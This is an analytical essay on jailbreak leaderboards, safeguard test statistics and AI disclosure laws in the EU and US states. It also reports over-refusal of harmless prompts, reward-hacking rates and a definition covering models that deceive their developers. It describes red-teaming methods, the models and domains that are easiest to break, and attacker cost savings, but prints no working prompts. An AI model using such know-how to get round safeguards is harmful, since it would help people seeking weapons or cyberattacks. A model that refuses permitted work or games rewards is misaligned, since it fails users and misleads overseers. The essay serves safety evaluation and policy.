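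FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), claims more than the data support. It says $58 was enough to develop an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every domain. The technical report requires success in only one domain, and most of the jailbreaks from the random search worked in only one. None worked on Grok 4.5 in biology. The post also gives a cost of $24 for cyber, which is another simple average. An attacker who stops at the first success would spend about $206 on cyber.

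### Why zero jailbreaks doesn't mean secure

After 1,000 random attacks with no success, the 95% upper bound on the share that would work is 0.3%, or 300,000 of the 100 million combinations in FAR.AI's collection. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol could each have that many universal jailbreaks within the collection and still produce this result.

Attackers who adapt their methods have already done better. AISI broke GPT-5.6's cyber safeguards in every round of its testing, though with inside information from OpenAI. Gleave said in the interview that his team typically needs weeks to find a universal jailbreak in the strongest models. The leaderboard's zero therefore supports only the claim that these two models resist fixed combinations of mostly public techniques.

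FAR.AI's past testing for AI companies, including Anthropic, may also have helped the winners. A developer that has seen FAR.AI's favourite techniques has had a chance to block them. Blocking them provides real protection, but the developer might do less well against a tester it had never worked with.

The zeros for biology are the least certain, because the grader missed a third of the biology answers that human reviewers counted as successful jailbreaks, compared with 11% in cyber. If it missed a third of the answers to every attack, an attack that worked on all 72 requests would score only 67% and fail the 75% test. But the grader is probably less likely to miss very detailed answers, and it did count ten universal biology jailbreaks by the expert on the older Grok 4.3.

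Grading errors are unlikely to explain the zeros for Anthropic and OpenAI as a whole. Reviewers read 100 answers each from the older Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 and, after a second look, found no successful jailbreaks.

The leaderboard also omits false positive rates, the share of harmless requests that each system blocks. Anthropic's system blocked all 360 plain requests to Fable 5 before the model could answer, which is impressive if the system still lets harmless questions through. Gleave said that when he asked Fable 5 how sake is fermented, it treated this as a biology question and passed him to a weaker model. FAR.AI tested Fable 5 before Anthropic loosened its biology blocking in August, so the result may not hold for the later version.

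### The Minimal Standard for Safeguards

FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards alongside the ranking. It requires developers to deploy reasonable, up-to-date defences so that no known or easily discovered version of the listed jailbreaks reliably produces usable help with weapons or cyberattacks. A model that fails is vulnerable to attacks its competitors already stop, but passing doesn't certify that a model is secure.

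The claim about failure is well supported, because two companies' models resisted the same 1,500 attacks. FAR.AI also points to defences that developers have described publicly, including monitoring a model's reasoning before it answers, reading signals from inside the model, and filtering requests and answers separately. A company whose model fails therefore can't easily argue that nobody knows how to do better.

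FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems. The standard would then need a fixed number of attacks and a pass mark. Suppose one in 1,000 random combinations is a universal jailbreak for some model. A test with 1,000 attacks would find no universal jailbreak 37% of the time, compared with less than 1% of the time for a test with 5,000. Without a fixed test size, a supplier could pass by choosing a tester who runs fewer attacks.

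FAR.AI left open-weight models out of the first version of the ranking while it worked out a fair way to treat them. Gleave said his team tests every leading open-weight release and has never needed more than a few hours to break one. So although Grok 4.5 was the weakest of the four models ranked, it was probably not the weakest model an attacker could choose.

### What FAR.AI withheld and what developers knew

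FAR.AI sent the companies an unredacted report before publication so they could correct errors and improve their safeguards. It also gave the affected developers the full transcripts of successful attacks. Governments, AI safety institutes, other frontier developers and established security researchers can request the unredacted report.

The public version is mostly at level 3 on the scale of detail, but it reaches level 4 where it outlines the general families of technique and charts how much some of them help. It shortens its two sample transcripts and leaves out the jailbreaks that produced them. FAR.AI also kept some attacks out of the test altogether, which is useful for later editions because developers can't prepare for attacks they have never seen.

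The companies had little time to act before publication. FAR.AI tested Grok 4.5 in the week of 13 July and published the results on 29 July, so SpaceXAI had at most 16 days to respond to them. Google had at most about a month for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Software security researchers often give developers 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. The report includes no replies from the four developers and doesn't state whether any of them had fixed the weaknesses by publication.

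A longer delay might not have changed much. Gleave estimates that developers need about a year of repeated testing to build strong safeguards. He also said that, in response to private reports, one company told FAR.AI that a universal jailbreak was "not on our roadmap", while another treated the same kind of output as its highest priority. If a company has already decided not to act, waiting another 90 days to publish mainly protects its reputation.

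### Other tests, other rankings

The technology company Cisco named weak models two months before FAR.AI did, when it published results for 15 closed models. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports that attackers who could continue over several messages succeeded 88% of the time against Grok 4.1 Fast and 73% against Gemini 3 Pro. The rates for Anthropic's Claude models were between 11% and 16%. Cisco used a different test on older versions, but SpaceXAI's and Google's models again did much worse than Anthropic's.

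Other parts of the ranking depended heavily on the test method. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had the lowest bypass rate in the longer conversations, at about 8%, but a relatively high rate when attackers sent a single message. Grok 4.1 Fast's rate fell by more than 40 percentage points when its reasoning mode was switched on. FAR.AI ran Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at their highest reasoning settings, so a customer who chooses a lower setting may get weaker protection than the leaderboard suggests.

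Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker, launched in December 2026, covers much more than misuse. iAfrica, drawing on a TechCrunch story, reports that it includes 17 benchmarks on subjects such as prompt injection, manipulative design, ideological bias and reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. The tracker also includes open-weight models, which matters to companies that host a model themselves because they don't get the developer's separate classifiers.

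A single ranking can mislead, as Google's results in the tracker show. Its Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon resisted prompt injection best, failing 2.3% and 2.5% of the time within 15 attacks. But its Gemini 3.8 Flash had a reward hacking rate of 62.8%, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%. A company choosing an agent to read incoming email would care most about prompt injection. These figures don't show whether Google has fixed the weaknesses that FAR.AI found, because they cover other models and other kinds of failure.

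On chemical and biological misuse, iAfrica reports only that safeguards weaken under sustained pressure. Repetition alone would produce some of this effect. If attempts were independent and requests equally hard, 15 attempts would raise the tracker's bypass rates for chemical weapons from 1.4% to about 19% for GPT-6.2 Astra, and from 5.7% to about 58% for Gemini 4 Neon. The actual rise from repetition is probably smaller, unless attackers learn from each refusal.

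Gray Swan says it funds its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. But it also sells security services and names Anthropic and OpenAI as users of its platform. Its *Stay Ahead of AI Threats* advertises that Gray Swan's research informed the safety evaluations of Claude Fable 5 and other Anthropic models. Anthropic and OpenAI models took the top seven places for reward hacking.

The other results give some reassurance about bias. Google beat both companies on prompt injection. Nvidia, which helped Gray Swan develop 12 new benchmarks, had the most vulnerable model on that test, at 94.3%. A customer may also rank well because it fixed the weaknesses Gray Swan found. Releasing the new benchmarks will help outsiders check some of the results, though making test material public also creates a problem.

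### Public and private prompts

A developer can train its model on a public test until the score improves, even if the model stays just as weak against new attacks. The data company Scale AI tries to prevent this by keeping part of its test private. Scale AI's *Fortress* reports that the test has more than 1,010 adversarial prompts, of which 500 are public. The prompts cover weapons, political violence and terrorism, and crimes including fraud.

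Other researchers can use the public half to repeat the test and criticise the questions. The private half shows whether a good public score reflects real improvement. If a model failed on 10% of the public prompts and 40% of equally difficult private ones, its developer had probably trained on the public set. However, outsiders have to trust Scale AI about the private half, and it won't stay fully private because testing a hosted model means sending the prompts to the developer's servers.

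Scale AI says it made the split to avoid contamination, but keeping prompts private also gives attackers less to copy. Gleave thinks the risk of publishing questions depends on the subject. He would be fairly comfortable publishing many cyber questions, because people already know what an attack involves. In biology, a list of questions that no model should answer could show someone which experiments are dangerous. He would prefer developers to share those lists privately.

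FORTRESS also measures how often models refuse harmless prompts, which FAR.AI's ranking does not. It pairs each public adversarial prompt with a harmless one on a similar subject. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a risk score of 13 out of 100 but refused 21% of the harmless prompts. OpenAI's o3 scored 16 and refused 7%. Scale AI ranks the two joint first on risk, so many buyers would prefer o3 for its lower refusal rate. DeepSeek R1 refused under 1% of the harmless prompts but had a risk score of 74. These models are old, but any current ranking would be more useful if it reported both numbers.

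### Should a ranking name the weakest model?

FAR.AI argues that an attacker refused by one model will try another, so everyone's safety depends on the weakest model within reach. This is a good reason to press the developers of the weakest models to improve, but it is also the main reason to worry about naming those models, because attackers can use the ranking to choose which model to try next.

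How much attackers learn from the ranking depends on what they already know. Cisco had named Grok and Gemini models in May, so the overall order added little for an experienced attacker. The breakdown by domain added more, since it shows that an attacker has a good chance of bypassing Grok 4.5's safeguards on explosives but would probably waste time trying on biology. A novice would still need a working jailbreak, which FAR.AI didn't publish.

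Buyers gain more from the names than attackers do, because buyers can't safely run this test themselves. A university choosing a model for its chemistry department has no set of weapons questions and no staff trained to judge the answers. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, hopes for a "race to the top". If buyers act on the names, companies with weaker models have a commercial reason to catch up.

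It is still unclear whether naming the weakest models produces that race. In FAR.AI's comparison of Grok 4.3 with Grok 4.5, the expert's universal jailbreaks for biology fell from ten to none, but their number stayed the same or rose in each of the other four domains. Both tests took place before the leaderboard came out, so its publication can't have caused the improvement in biology or the lack of improvement elsewhere.

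FAR.AI could check whether developers had improved their safeguards in general by running both its original attacks and the ones it held back on the next Grok and Gemini models. If the bypass rate fell for both sets, they would have. If it fell only for the original attacks, they would have learned to pass the test. Even a general improvement might have happened without the ranking, but if a company ignored private reports for months and then fixed the named weaknesses soon after publication, that would be fairly good evidence that the public pressure had worked.

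FAR.AI could also give attackers less help without hiding the names. It could publish each model's overall result immediately and give the domain breakdown only to developers, governments and serious buyers until a fixed date. The public would still know which companies had weaker safeguards, but attackers would have to work out for themselves where those safeguards were weakest. The date would need to be set in advance, because if publication waited for a fix, a company could keep its worst domain secret by never fixing it.

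## Laws on what developers must publish and may redact

FAR.AI, Cisco and Gray Swan voluntarily publish results about other companies' models, but a developer's duty to disclose its own safeguard tests comes from law. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois now have disclosure rules for developers of the most advanced models, though none requires them to publish a bypass rate. The EU requires developers to send detailed test results to officials, while the state laws rely mainly on public summaries written by the developers.

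### What the EU's AI Office receives

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include help with weapons and large cyberattacks. The Act gives little detail on how to do this, so the European Commission appointed independent experts to draft a code with specific steps. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out the commitments on safety and security, which the experts assumed would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

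Companies can choose whether to sign the Code. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the benefit of signing as a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators will assume a company that follows the Code also complies with the Act, but the Code itself states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A company that doesn't sign has the same duties under the Act and must show in some other way that it meets them. On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce those duties by requesting information, obtaining access to models and ordering recalls, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

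Signatories must test their safeguards against jailbreaks, and the tests must be more thorough the more their case for release depends on those safeguards. They report the results to the Commission's AI Office in a Model Report, which is due by the time the model goes on the market. Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the text, lists what the report must contain, including:

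- all test results relevant to understanding the systemic risks, and how the developer ran and scored each test
- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, plus any others that matter for understanding a risk
- the limitations of each safeguard
- the access and resources that internal and outside testers had
- a detailed argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, and the conditions under which it would no longer hold

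The list covers most of what a reader needs to interpret a bypass rate, but it does not specifically mention false positives. Officials can use the samples to check some of the grading themselves, but five are only enough to reveal a very poor grader. If a grader misjudges 20% of answers, five random samples will contain no grading errors about a third of the time. The AI Office can ask for more samples.

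Developers may redact the AI Office's copy of the report only where national security law requires it. They must update the report if something materially undermines their argument for release, as a serious new jailbreak might. For their most capable models, they must also send an update at least every six months, with some exceptions.

### What the EU's public receives

The duty to publish is much weaker. Signatories must publish a summary of the Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they don't have to publish one for a model at least as safe as an earlier one. The summary must describe the results and the safeguards at a high level. Signatories may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would make the safeguards less effective if published. They don't have to mark what they removed or explain why.

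The Code doesn't state who decides whether a summary is necessary, so the company presumably makes the first judgement. It could argue that the public doesn't need a summary because the AI Office already has the full report, but that argument is weak for safeguards. Outside researchers have found many of the known jailbreaks, and they can look for gaps more efficiently if they know what a developer has already tested.

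The first ground for removal clearly covers a working jailbreak (level 5 on the scale of detail) and usually covers the type of weakness behind it (level 4). It is a poor reason to withhold a bypass rate or the number of attempts. But a company that publishes only a high-level description can omit those figures without relying on any ground for removal.

The Code also limits how long signatories can delay publication by some independent evaluators. After releasing a model, signatories must give these evaluators free access to it, including a version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who publish, as long as they follow certain rules, including the signatory's disclosure procedure. That procedure can delay publication by at most 30 business days after the signatory learns of a finding.

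This limit is far stricter than the open-ended secrecy in OpenAI's and Anthropic's biology bounties. However, the Code treats bug bounties and evaluator access separately, so bounty participants may not be able to rely on it. A company can also extend the delay in exceptional cases, such as when disclosure would materially increase the risk. That exception would probably cover a working biological jailbreak, but it would be much harder to apply to the mere fact that someone had found one.

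### California's transparency report

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires developers to publish a transparency report by the time they release a new or substantially modified frontier model, according to Mayer Brown (2025). Most of the required contents are basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must also summarise their catastrophic risk assessments, give the results and disclose whether outside evaluators took part. The law firm ZwillGen notes that a system card can fulfil these obligations.

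SB 53 lets developers redact information when necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. To guard against overuse, it requires them to describe the character and justification of each redaction in the published version, as far as the reason for the redaction allows, and to keep the unredacted information for five years. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

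These protections have a large gap because the law requires a summary of the risk assessment, not the assessment itself. A developer has to justify redacting a sentence from a published document, but not leaving it out of the summary. A short, vague summary can therefore hide more than a long, heavily redacted document, and readers of the summary can't tell that anything is missing.

State officials don't automatically receive a fuller version. Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), an incident report needs only a short,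 plain description of what happened. The law exempts these reports from the California Public Records Act, so the public can't obtain them through a records request, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits starting in 2030. Its sponsors dropped that requirement in response to opposition, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

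### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed the original version in December 2025 and an amended one in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment brought the act closer to California's law by adopting the same revenue threshold. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that it also cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. New York requires transparency reports too, and it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. But lawmakers removed independent audits from this law as well, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

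Illinois kept independent audits in SB 315, enacted in 2026, which requires large developers to have their compliance audited every year from 1 January 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes detailed rules on auditors' competence and conflicts of interest. After each audit, the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report.

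The redacted copy of Illinois's audit report closes part of the gap in California's law, because someone other than the developer writes the report and readers can see where the developer has removed something. As in California, the developer must describe and justify what it removed, and the permitted grounds for redaction are the same. However, the state's attorney general and emergency management agency also receive the redacted version, according to DLA Piper (2026). Illinois officials may therefore see no more of an audit than the public does, whereas the EU's AI Office receives a Model Report with almost no redactions. The developer must keep the audit report for the life of the model plus five years, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), so the full text should still exist if investigators later need it.

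A compliance audit also doesn't test safeguards. An auditor might confirm that a company did the red teaming it promised, without attacking the model or judging whether a 6% bypass rate is acceptable. The more specific the company's promises are, the more readers will learn about its safeguards.

Federal rules could eventually replace the Illinois audit. Illinois can designate federal requirements that are at least substantially equivalent to parts of SB 315, and developers that meet them would satisfy those parts, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. If a federal audit stayed confidential, the public could lose access to the redacted report unless Illinois required publication for an audit to count as equivalent.

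### The federal route

No such federal audit requirement exists yet. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 told agencies to design, by 1 August, a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to models before release. The government can have access for up to 30 days before the developer gives the model to other trusted partners. A rejected draft from May allowed 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

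Thirty days is long enough to find many jailbreaks, since AISI needed only six hours of expert time for GPT-5.5, but it may be too short to fix one and test the fix. The order is mainly about what models can do. According to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency must develop a classified process for measuring cyber capabilities and decide which models the framework covers.

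This process will probably give the public little information. The measurements are classified, and the order makes government access subject to confidentiality and nondisclosure requirements, as NTD's *Trump Signs AI ‘Cyber Defense’ Executive Order* (2026) reports. The order disclaims any authority to create licensing or preclearance requirements, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026). Ten days later the government used export controls to force Claude Fable 5 off the market, so developers may not see cooperation as entirely voluntary.

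The order's vulnerability clearinghouse is unlikely to fill the gap. Mayer Brown's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026) lists vulnerability coordination among the measures to strengthen federal cybersecurity. That purpose fits software flaws better than AI model jailbreaks, so the order's clearinghouse differs from the one Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose for jailbreaks.

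On 29 September 2026, Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a further voluntary accord. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is not legally enforceable, and an external audit does not by itself make the findings public.

### One jailbreak under each set of rules

Suppose a large developer has signed the EU Code and sells its models in Europe and the United States. Two months before a release, an outside red team finds a universal jailbreak for requests about biological weapons. It succeeds in 450 of 500 attempts. The developer trains a new classifier and repeats the test, and the jailbreak now succeeds in 30 of 500 attempts, or 6%. If attempts are independent, someone who tries the jailbreak 20 times still has a 71% chance of succeeding at least once. The developer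 decides that its monitoring will catch people who keep trying, and it releases the model.

| Rules | What officials receive | What the public receives | What the developer may remove from the public version |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Both bypass rates, sample answers, the remaining weakness and the argument for release | A high-level summary, if one is necessary | Anything that would weaken the safeguards, and sensitive commercial information |
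| California's SB 53 | No separate report on this finding | A summary of the risk assessment, its results and the role of outside evaluators | Whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey other laws |
| Illinois's SB 315, audits from 2028 | The redacted audit report | The same redacted report and a summary | The same as in California |
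| June 2026 executive order | Access to the model, if the developer volunteers | Nothing that the developer has to publish | Does not apply |

New York's result would probably be close to California's, since the amendment aligned the two laws.

The AI Office may well receive the jailbreak itself. The Code requires developers to hand over exchanges with the model that materially inform the understanding of a risk, and a successful attack on biological safeguards surely does. Before selling the model, the developer must also conclude that the remaining risk is acceptable, with a safety margin for the chance that people get around the safeguards. The AI Office could question whether monitoring makes up for a 71% chance that the jailbreak succeeds.

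The developer could keep the prompt out of every public document, and the type of weakness too, at least until it had a better fix. Whether it could withhold the 6% figure is less clear. A developer might argue that the figure would encourage attackers to keep trying, but it applies only to people who already have this jailbreak, and they would discover the same thing after a few attempts.

In practice the developer wouldn't need that argument, because no rule requires it to publish the 6% figure. In California it could write that outside experts had tested its biological safeguards and that it judged the remaining risk acceptable. That statement might well satisfy the duty to summarise the results, although a regulator could argue that it misleads readers by omitting a known universal jailbreak. A claim that testers had found no universal jailbreak would be false and almost certainly material.

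A jailbreak that a hired red team finds before release probably would not count as a critical safety incident in California, because it has harmed nobody and the statute's definition covers matters such as deaths, injuries and models that deceive their developers. If a criminal later used the jailbreak to cause a death, the developer would have to report it within 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York and Illinois, and 10 days under the EU Code. The Code also requires the developer to later give officials an analysis of the causes, including the inputs used and how the safeguards failed, though the public might learn only that an incident had occurred.

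### Redaction in practice

OpenAI's summary of its safeguards in the GPT-5.6 system card gives a reason for the removals but doesn't describe what kind of information OpenAI removed. Readers can't tell whether OpenAI cut the number of AISI's testing rounds for safety or brevity, or whether the internal report never included it. FAR.AI disclosed more about what it withheld from the AI Security Leaderboard, although no law required it to.

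The public may learn more from a developer's own safety framework than from the reporting rules. SB 53 requires large developers to publish such a framework and comply with it. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, includes a sample commitment for models that could help novices make chemical or biological weapons. Before release, the developer would verify that thousands of hours of red teaming cannot find a universal jailbreak. A company that adopted this wording would break its own framework by releasing the model in the example, and from 2028 an Illinois auditor could report the breach. Companies may respond by making vaguer promises, such as a commitment to "robust" safeguards, which would be much easier to keep and would leave an auditor much less to check.

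## Whether published results help attackers more than defenders

California and Illinois let developers cut details from public documents if publishing those details would endanger safety, and the EU Code allows similar cuts in public summaries. Cutting a detail protects people only if publishing it would help attackers more than defenders. Security specialists have argued for decades about when publishing software flaws does so. Most now favour openness, but their reasons apply well to only some safeguard results.

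### The case for openness in software

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher must not depend on secrecy and should cause no trouble if the enemy steals it. Only the key has to stay secret, as the security expert Bruce Schneier (2002) explains in *Crypto-Gram*. This is a good argument for publishing how a safeguard works, as Anthropic did with its Constitutional Classifiers, but it leaves open whether to publish where a safeguard currently fails.

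Bellovin and Bush (2002), in *Security Through Obscurity Considered Dangerous*, extend the argument to flaws, writing that hiding a flaw makes a repair less likely and an attack more likely. Some hackers gain status by sharing discoveries, so news of a flaw can spread quickly among them while most defenders know nothing about it. Bellovin and Bush still think the manufacturer should get a short early warning.

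Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”*, ask what AI developers can learn from this history. They concede that hiding a design can help, because attackers must first work out what they are dealing with. But they object to relying on secrecy, because it can make a company overconfident and it keeps out people who would otherwise find the company's mistakes. They give the example of AOL and Netflix, which published user data they believed was anonymous. Researchers showed that they could still identify people in it, and organisations now seem less willing to publish such data.

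Companies have often preferred secrecy. In 2001 Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response centre, called the publication of flaws "information anarchy" and argued that it armed hackers, according to Schneier's *Bug secrecy vs. full disclosure* (2001). This argument is strongest when attackers wouldn't find the flaw themselves, and the evidence on that is mixed. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) found that a second person rediscovered 12.7% of the software flaws studied, from 10.8% for Chrome to 21.9% for Android. A RAND study of undisclosed flaws found a rate of about 6% in a typical year, as The Intercept (2017) reported. But at 6% a year, the chance that someone rediscovers a flaw within eight years is 1 − 0.94^8, or about 39%.

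Neither figure covers jailbreaks. Rediscovery is probably common for weakly defended models, since FAR.AI's random search found dozens of universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 using mostly public techniques. The rate for well-defended models is unclear, but developers could provide some evidence by publishing the share of bounty reports that duplicate an earlier one.

Advocates of openness also argue that publicity forces companies to act. In *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'*, Schneier (2007) argues that companies treat software flaws as a public relations problem because the flaws hurt users far more than they hurt the companies. He says companies ignored flaws that researchers reported privately and dismissed those announced without details as "theoretical". He claims that companies began to fix flaws routinely only after researchers published full details.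 He accepts coordinated disclosure, but only while full publication remains a threat. Shostack + Friends Blog's *“Faux” Disclosure* goes further and argues that the threat itself forces companies to act.

Participants in OpenAI's and Anthropic's biology bounties have signed agreements not to publish their findings. The agreements keep dangerous prompts private, but they also remove much of the pressure that made coordinated disclosure work for software, where researchers could threaten to publish a flaw if the company didn't fix it.

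### Where jailbreaks differ from software flaws

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) warn AI researchers against borrowing conclusions from software security. In their framework, publication helps attackers to the extent that they can use the information and would not have obtained it otherwise. It helps defenders if they learn something new from it, a good fix exists, and the fix can reach everyone who needs it.

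Publishing a software flaw often helps defenders more than attackers. A company can write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw, and users' computers install it automatically. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with a weakness in master-key systems, in which one key opens every door in a building. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out the master key from an ordinary one, and locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible. The only complete fix was to stop using master keys, and building owners would have had to replace their locks by hand.

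Jailbreaks of hosted models resemble software flaws in that the developer can update its safeguards for all users at once. But the update may be only a partial fix. FAR.AI adapted most of the public prompts it collected because it expected developers to have blocked the exact wording. Its paper *AI Security Leaderboard* explains that the underlying mechanism carries over to new attacks. A description of a mechanism (level 4 on the scale of detail) may therefore stay useful to attackers for longer than a working prompt (level 5). The same mechanism may also work on another company's model, so one developer's fix doesn't make publication safe for everyone.

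The effect of publishing a jailbreak depends partly on whether the fix is complete. Suppose a developer would take six months to fix a jailbreak after a private report but only two months if the public knew about it, and that misuse is proportional to the number of attackers multiplied by the time they have. With a complete fix, publication reduces misuse unless it at least triples the number of attackers.

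If the fix leaves 20% of the risk in place, a year without publication is equivalent to 6 + 0.2 × 6 = 7.2 months of full exposure, and a year with publication is equivalent to 2 + 0.2 × 10 = 4 months. In this case, publication increases misuse if the number of attackers rises by a factor of more than 1.8. If the developer would work equally fast after a private report, publication needs another benefit to justify even a small rise in attacks.

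Publishing a working jailbreak for weapons questions could easily raise the number of capable attackers by 80%, because it would add people who could never have found one themselves. Publishing a headline result is unlikely to cause an increase that large.

In its post on Fable 5's cyber safeguards, Anthropic endorses the security community's view that responsible disclosure of software flaws helps defenders more than attackers. But its biology bounty forbids participants to disclose jailbreaks without permission, even after a fix. The two positions are consistent if the fixes are partial or the same prompts work on other companies' models.

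### Who counts as a defender

Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, argues that publication helps defenders most when there are many of them, nobody can reach them privately, and no central authority can impose a fix. An army, by contrast, can inform its own side and order it to act. The developer of a hosted model is closer to an army, since a private report is enough for it to start work on a fix.

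Swire also argues that secrecy protects little when attackers can test the defences easily and repeatedly. One variable in his model, according to Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004), is how much an attacker learns from each attempt. Developers can limit this somewhat by banning suspicious accounts and not explaining why they blocked a request, but these measures also make it harder for honest users to report a wrongly blocked request.

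Swire's conditions suggest that hiding a jailbreak does little to protect users of a weak model, because attackers can easily find another. Publishing it also adds little protection if the developer acts on private reports, but the earlier cases showed that some developers don't.

Customers are defenders too, although they can't repair the model. A bank can choose a different model, add its own filter or stop an AI agent from making payments. The AOL and Netflix example shows that publication can protect people even when no complete fix exists, because they can stop relying on a defence that doesn't work. To do that, a customer needs to know how often and where the safeguard fails, but rarely needs the jailbreak itself.

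Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) takes up their conclusion and adds that publication helps defenders less when flaws are harder to fix. However, Shevlane and Dafoe focused mainly on research that people could misuse directly, such as voice-imitation software, which criminals have used to impersonate a company's chief executive on the telephone. Their framework applies to safeguard tests better than their conclusion does, because developers can improve a safeguard such as a classifier but can't patch people's habit of trusting a familiar voice.

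### What each level of detail is worth

Shevlane and Dafoe expect publication to be most helpful to attackers who are skilled enough to use the information but not skilled enough to discover it. They call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone", and its position depends on what a report reveals.

| Level | What an outsider gains | What an attacker saves |
|---|---|---|
| 1. That a test took place | A reason to ask for the results | Almost nothing |
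| 2. The headline result | A check on the claim that the safeguards held | Very little, unless people believed the model was unbreakable |
| 3. Results by model or harm domain | A basis for choosing a model or pressing its developer to improve | The search for the weakest target |
| 4. The type of weakness | A way to look for the same weakness in other models | Much of the search for a jailbreak |
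| 5. The working attack | The means to repeat the test and check a fix | The whole search, and the skill it requires |

At level 5, the Goldilocks zone includes people with almost no skill. Other researchers also benefit, because they can repeat the attack and check the original tester's grading. But a publisher can give them most of that benefit privately, as FAR.AI does by offering its unredacted report to established researchers on request. Full publication is therefore hard to justify while any widely used model remains vulnerable.

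Level 4 is more difficult because a public description of a weakness would reach attackers at the same time as developers outside the Frontier Model Forum, who may otherwise never hear that their own models share it. Whether publishing helps attackers more than defenders depends heavily on how hard the weakness was to find, which the leaderboard's costs help illustrate.

### How much a ranking saves an attacker

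In FAR.AI's random search, a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5, the weakest of the four models ranked, cost $58 on average. An attacker who didn't know the ranking and spent equally on all four models until Grok broke would spend about 4 × $58 = $232. Knowing the ranking would save that attacker about $174, because they could spend the $58 on Grok alone.

In general, knowing which of n models is weakest saves an attacker (n − 1) × c, where c is the cost of breaking that model, so the saving depends on how strong the weakest model is. The cyber figures below come from FAR.AI's estimate of what an attacker would spend to find a first jailbreak. The last row is hypothetical and uses the minimum cost that FAR.AI calculated for models it couldn't break.

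| Case | Cost on the weakest model | Cost of an equal search of four models | Saving from the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one domain, average cost | $58 | $232 | $174 |
| Cyber, with a cheap first test of each candidate | $206 | $824 | $618 |
| Cyber, with a full test of every candidate | $954 | $3,816 | $2,862 |
| If the weakest model were as strong as FAR.AI's minimum for the best two | $14,200 | $56,800 | $42,600 |

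The calculation assumes that the attacker has already built tools like FAR.AI's, that no company bans the attacker's accounts, that any of the four models would be useful enough, and that the search costs the average amount. A real attacker might get lucky and find a bypass for Gemini 3.1 Pro first. If search costs follow an exponential distribution around FAR.AI's averages, allowing for this lowers the cost from $232 to about $190.

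Account bans could change the result more. An attacker who searches all four models is exposed to monitoring by four companies, including the two with the strongest safeguards. The ranking lets the attacker avoid those two, which could be worth far more than $174. Attackers without ready-made tools would also save more, mostly in time. If an unaided search took ten hours per model, the ranking would save 30 hours.

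Published results save attackers little compared with what buyers gain, since FAR.AI spent roughly $8,700 on random attacks against the two weakest models alone. Gleave and Barton-Cooper also cite a report that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking, and such a group could compare models without published results.

The last row of the table, however, shows that a ranking would save attackers tens of thousands of dollars if every developer improved its safeguards until the weakest model cost $14,200 to break. Rankings are therefore safest to publish when some models are very easy to break, which is also when buyers need them most. Once all the leading models are hard to break, publishers would have more reason to delay releasing the breakdown by domain.

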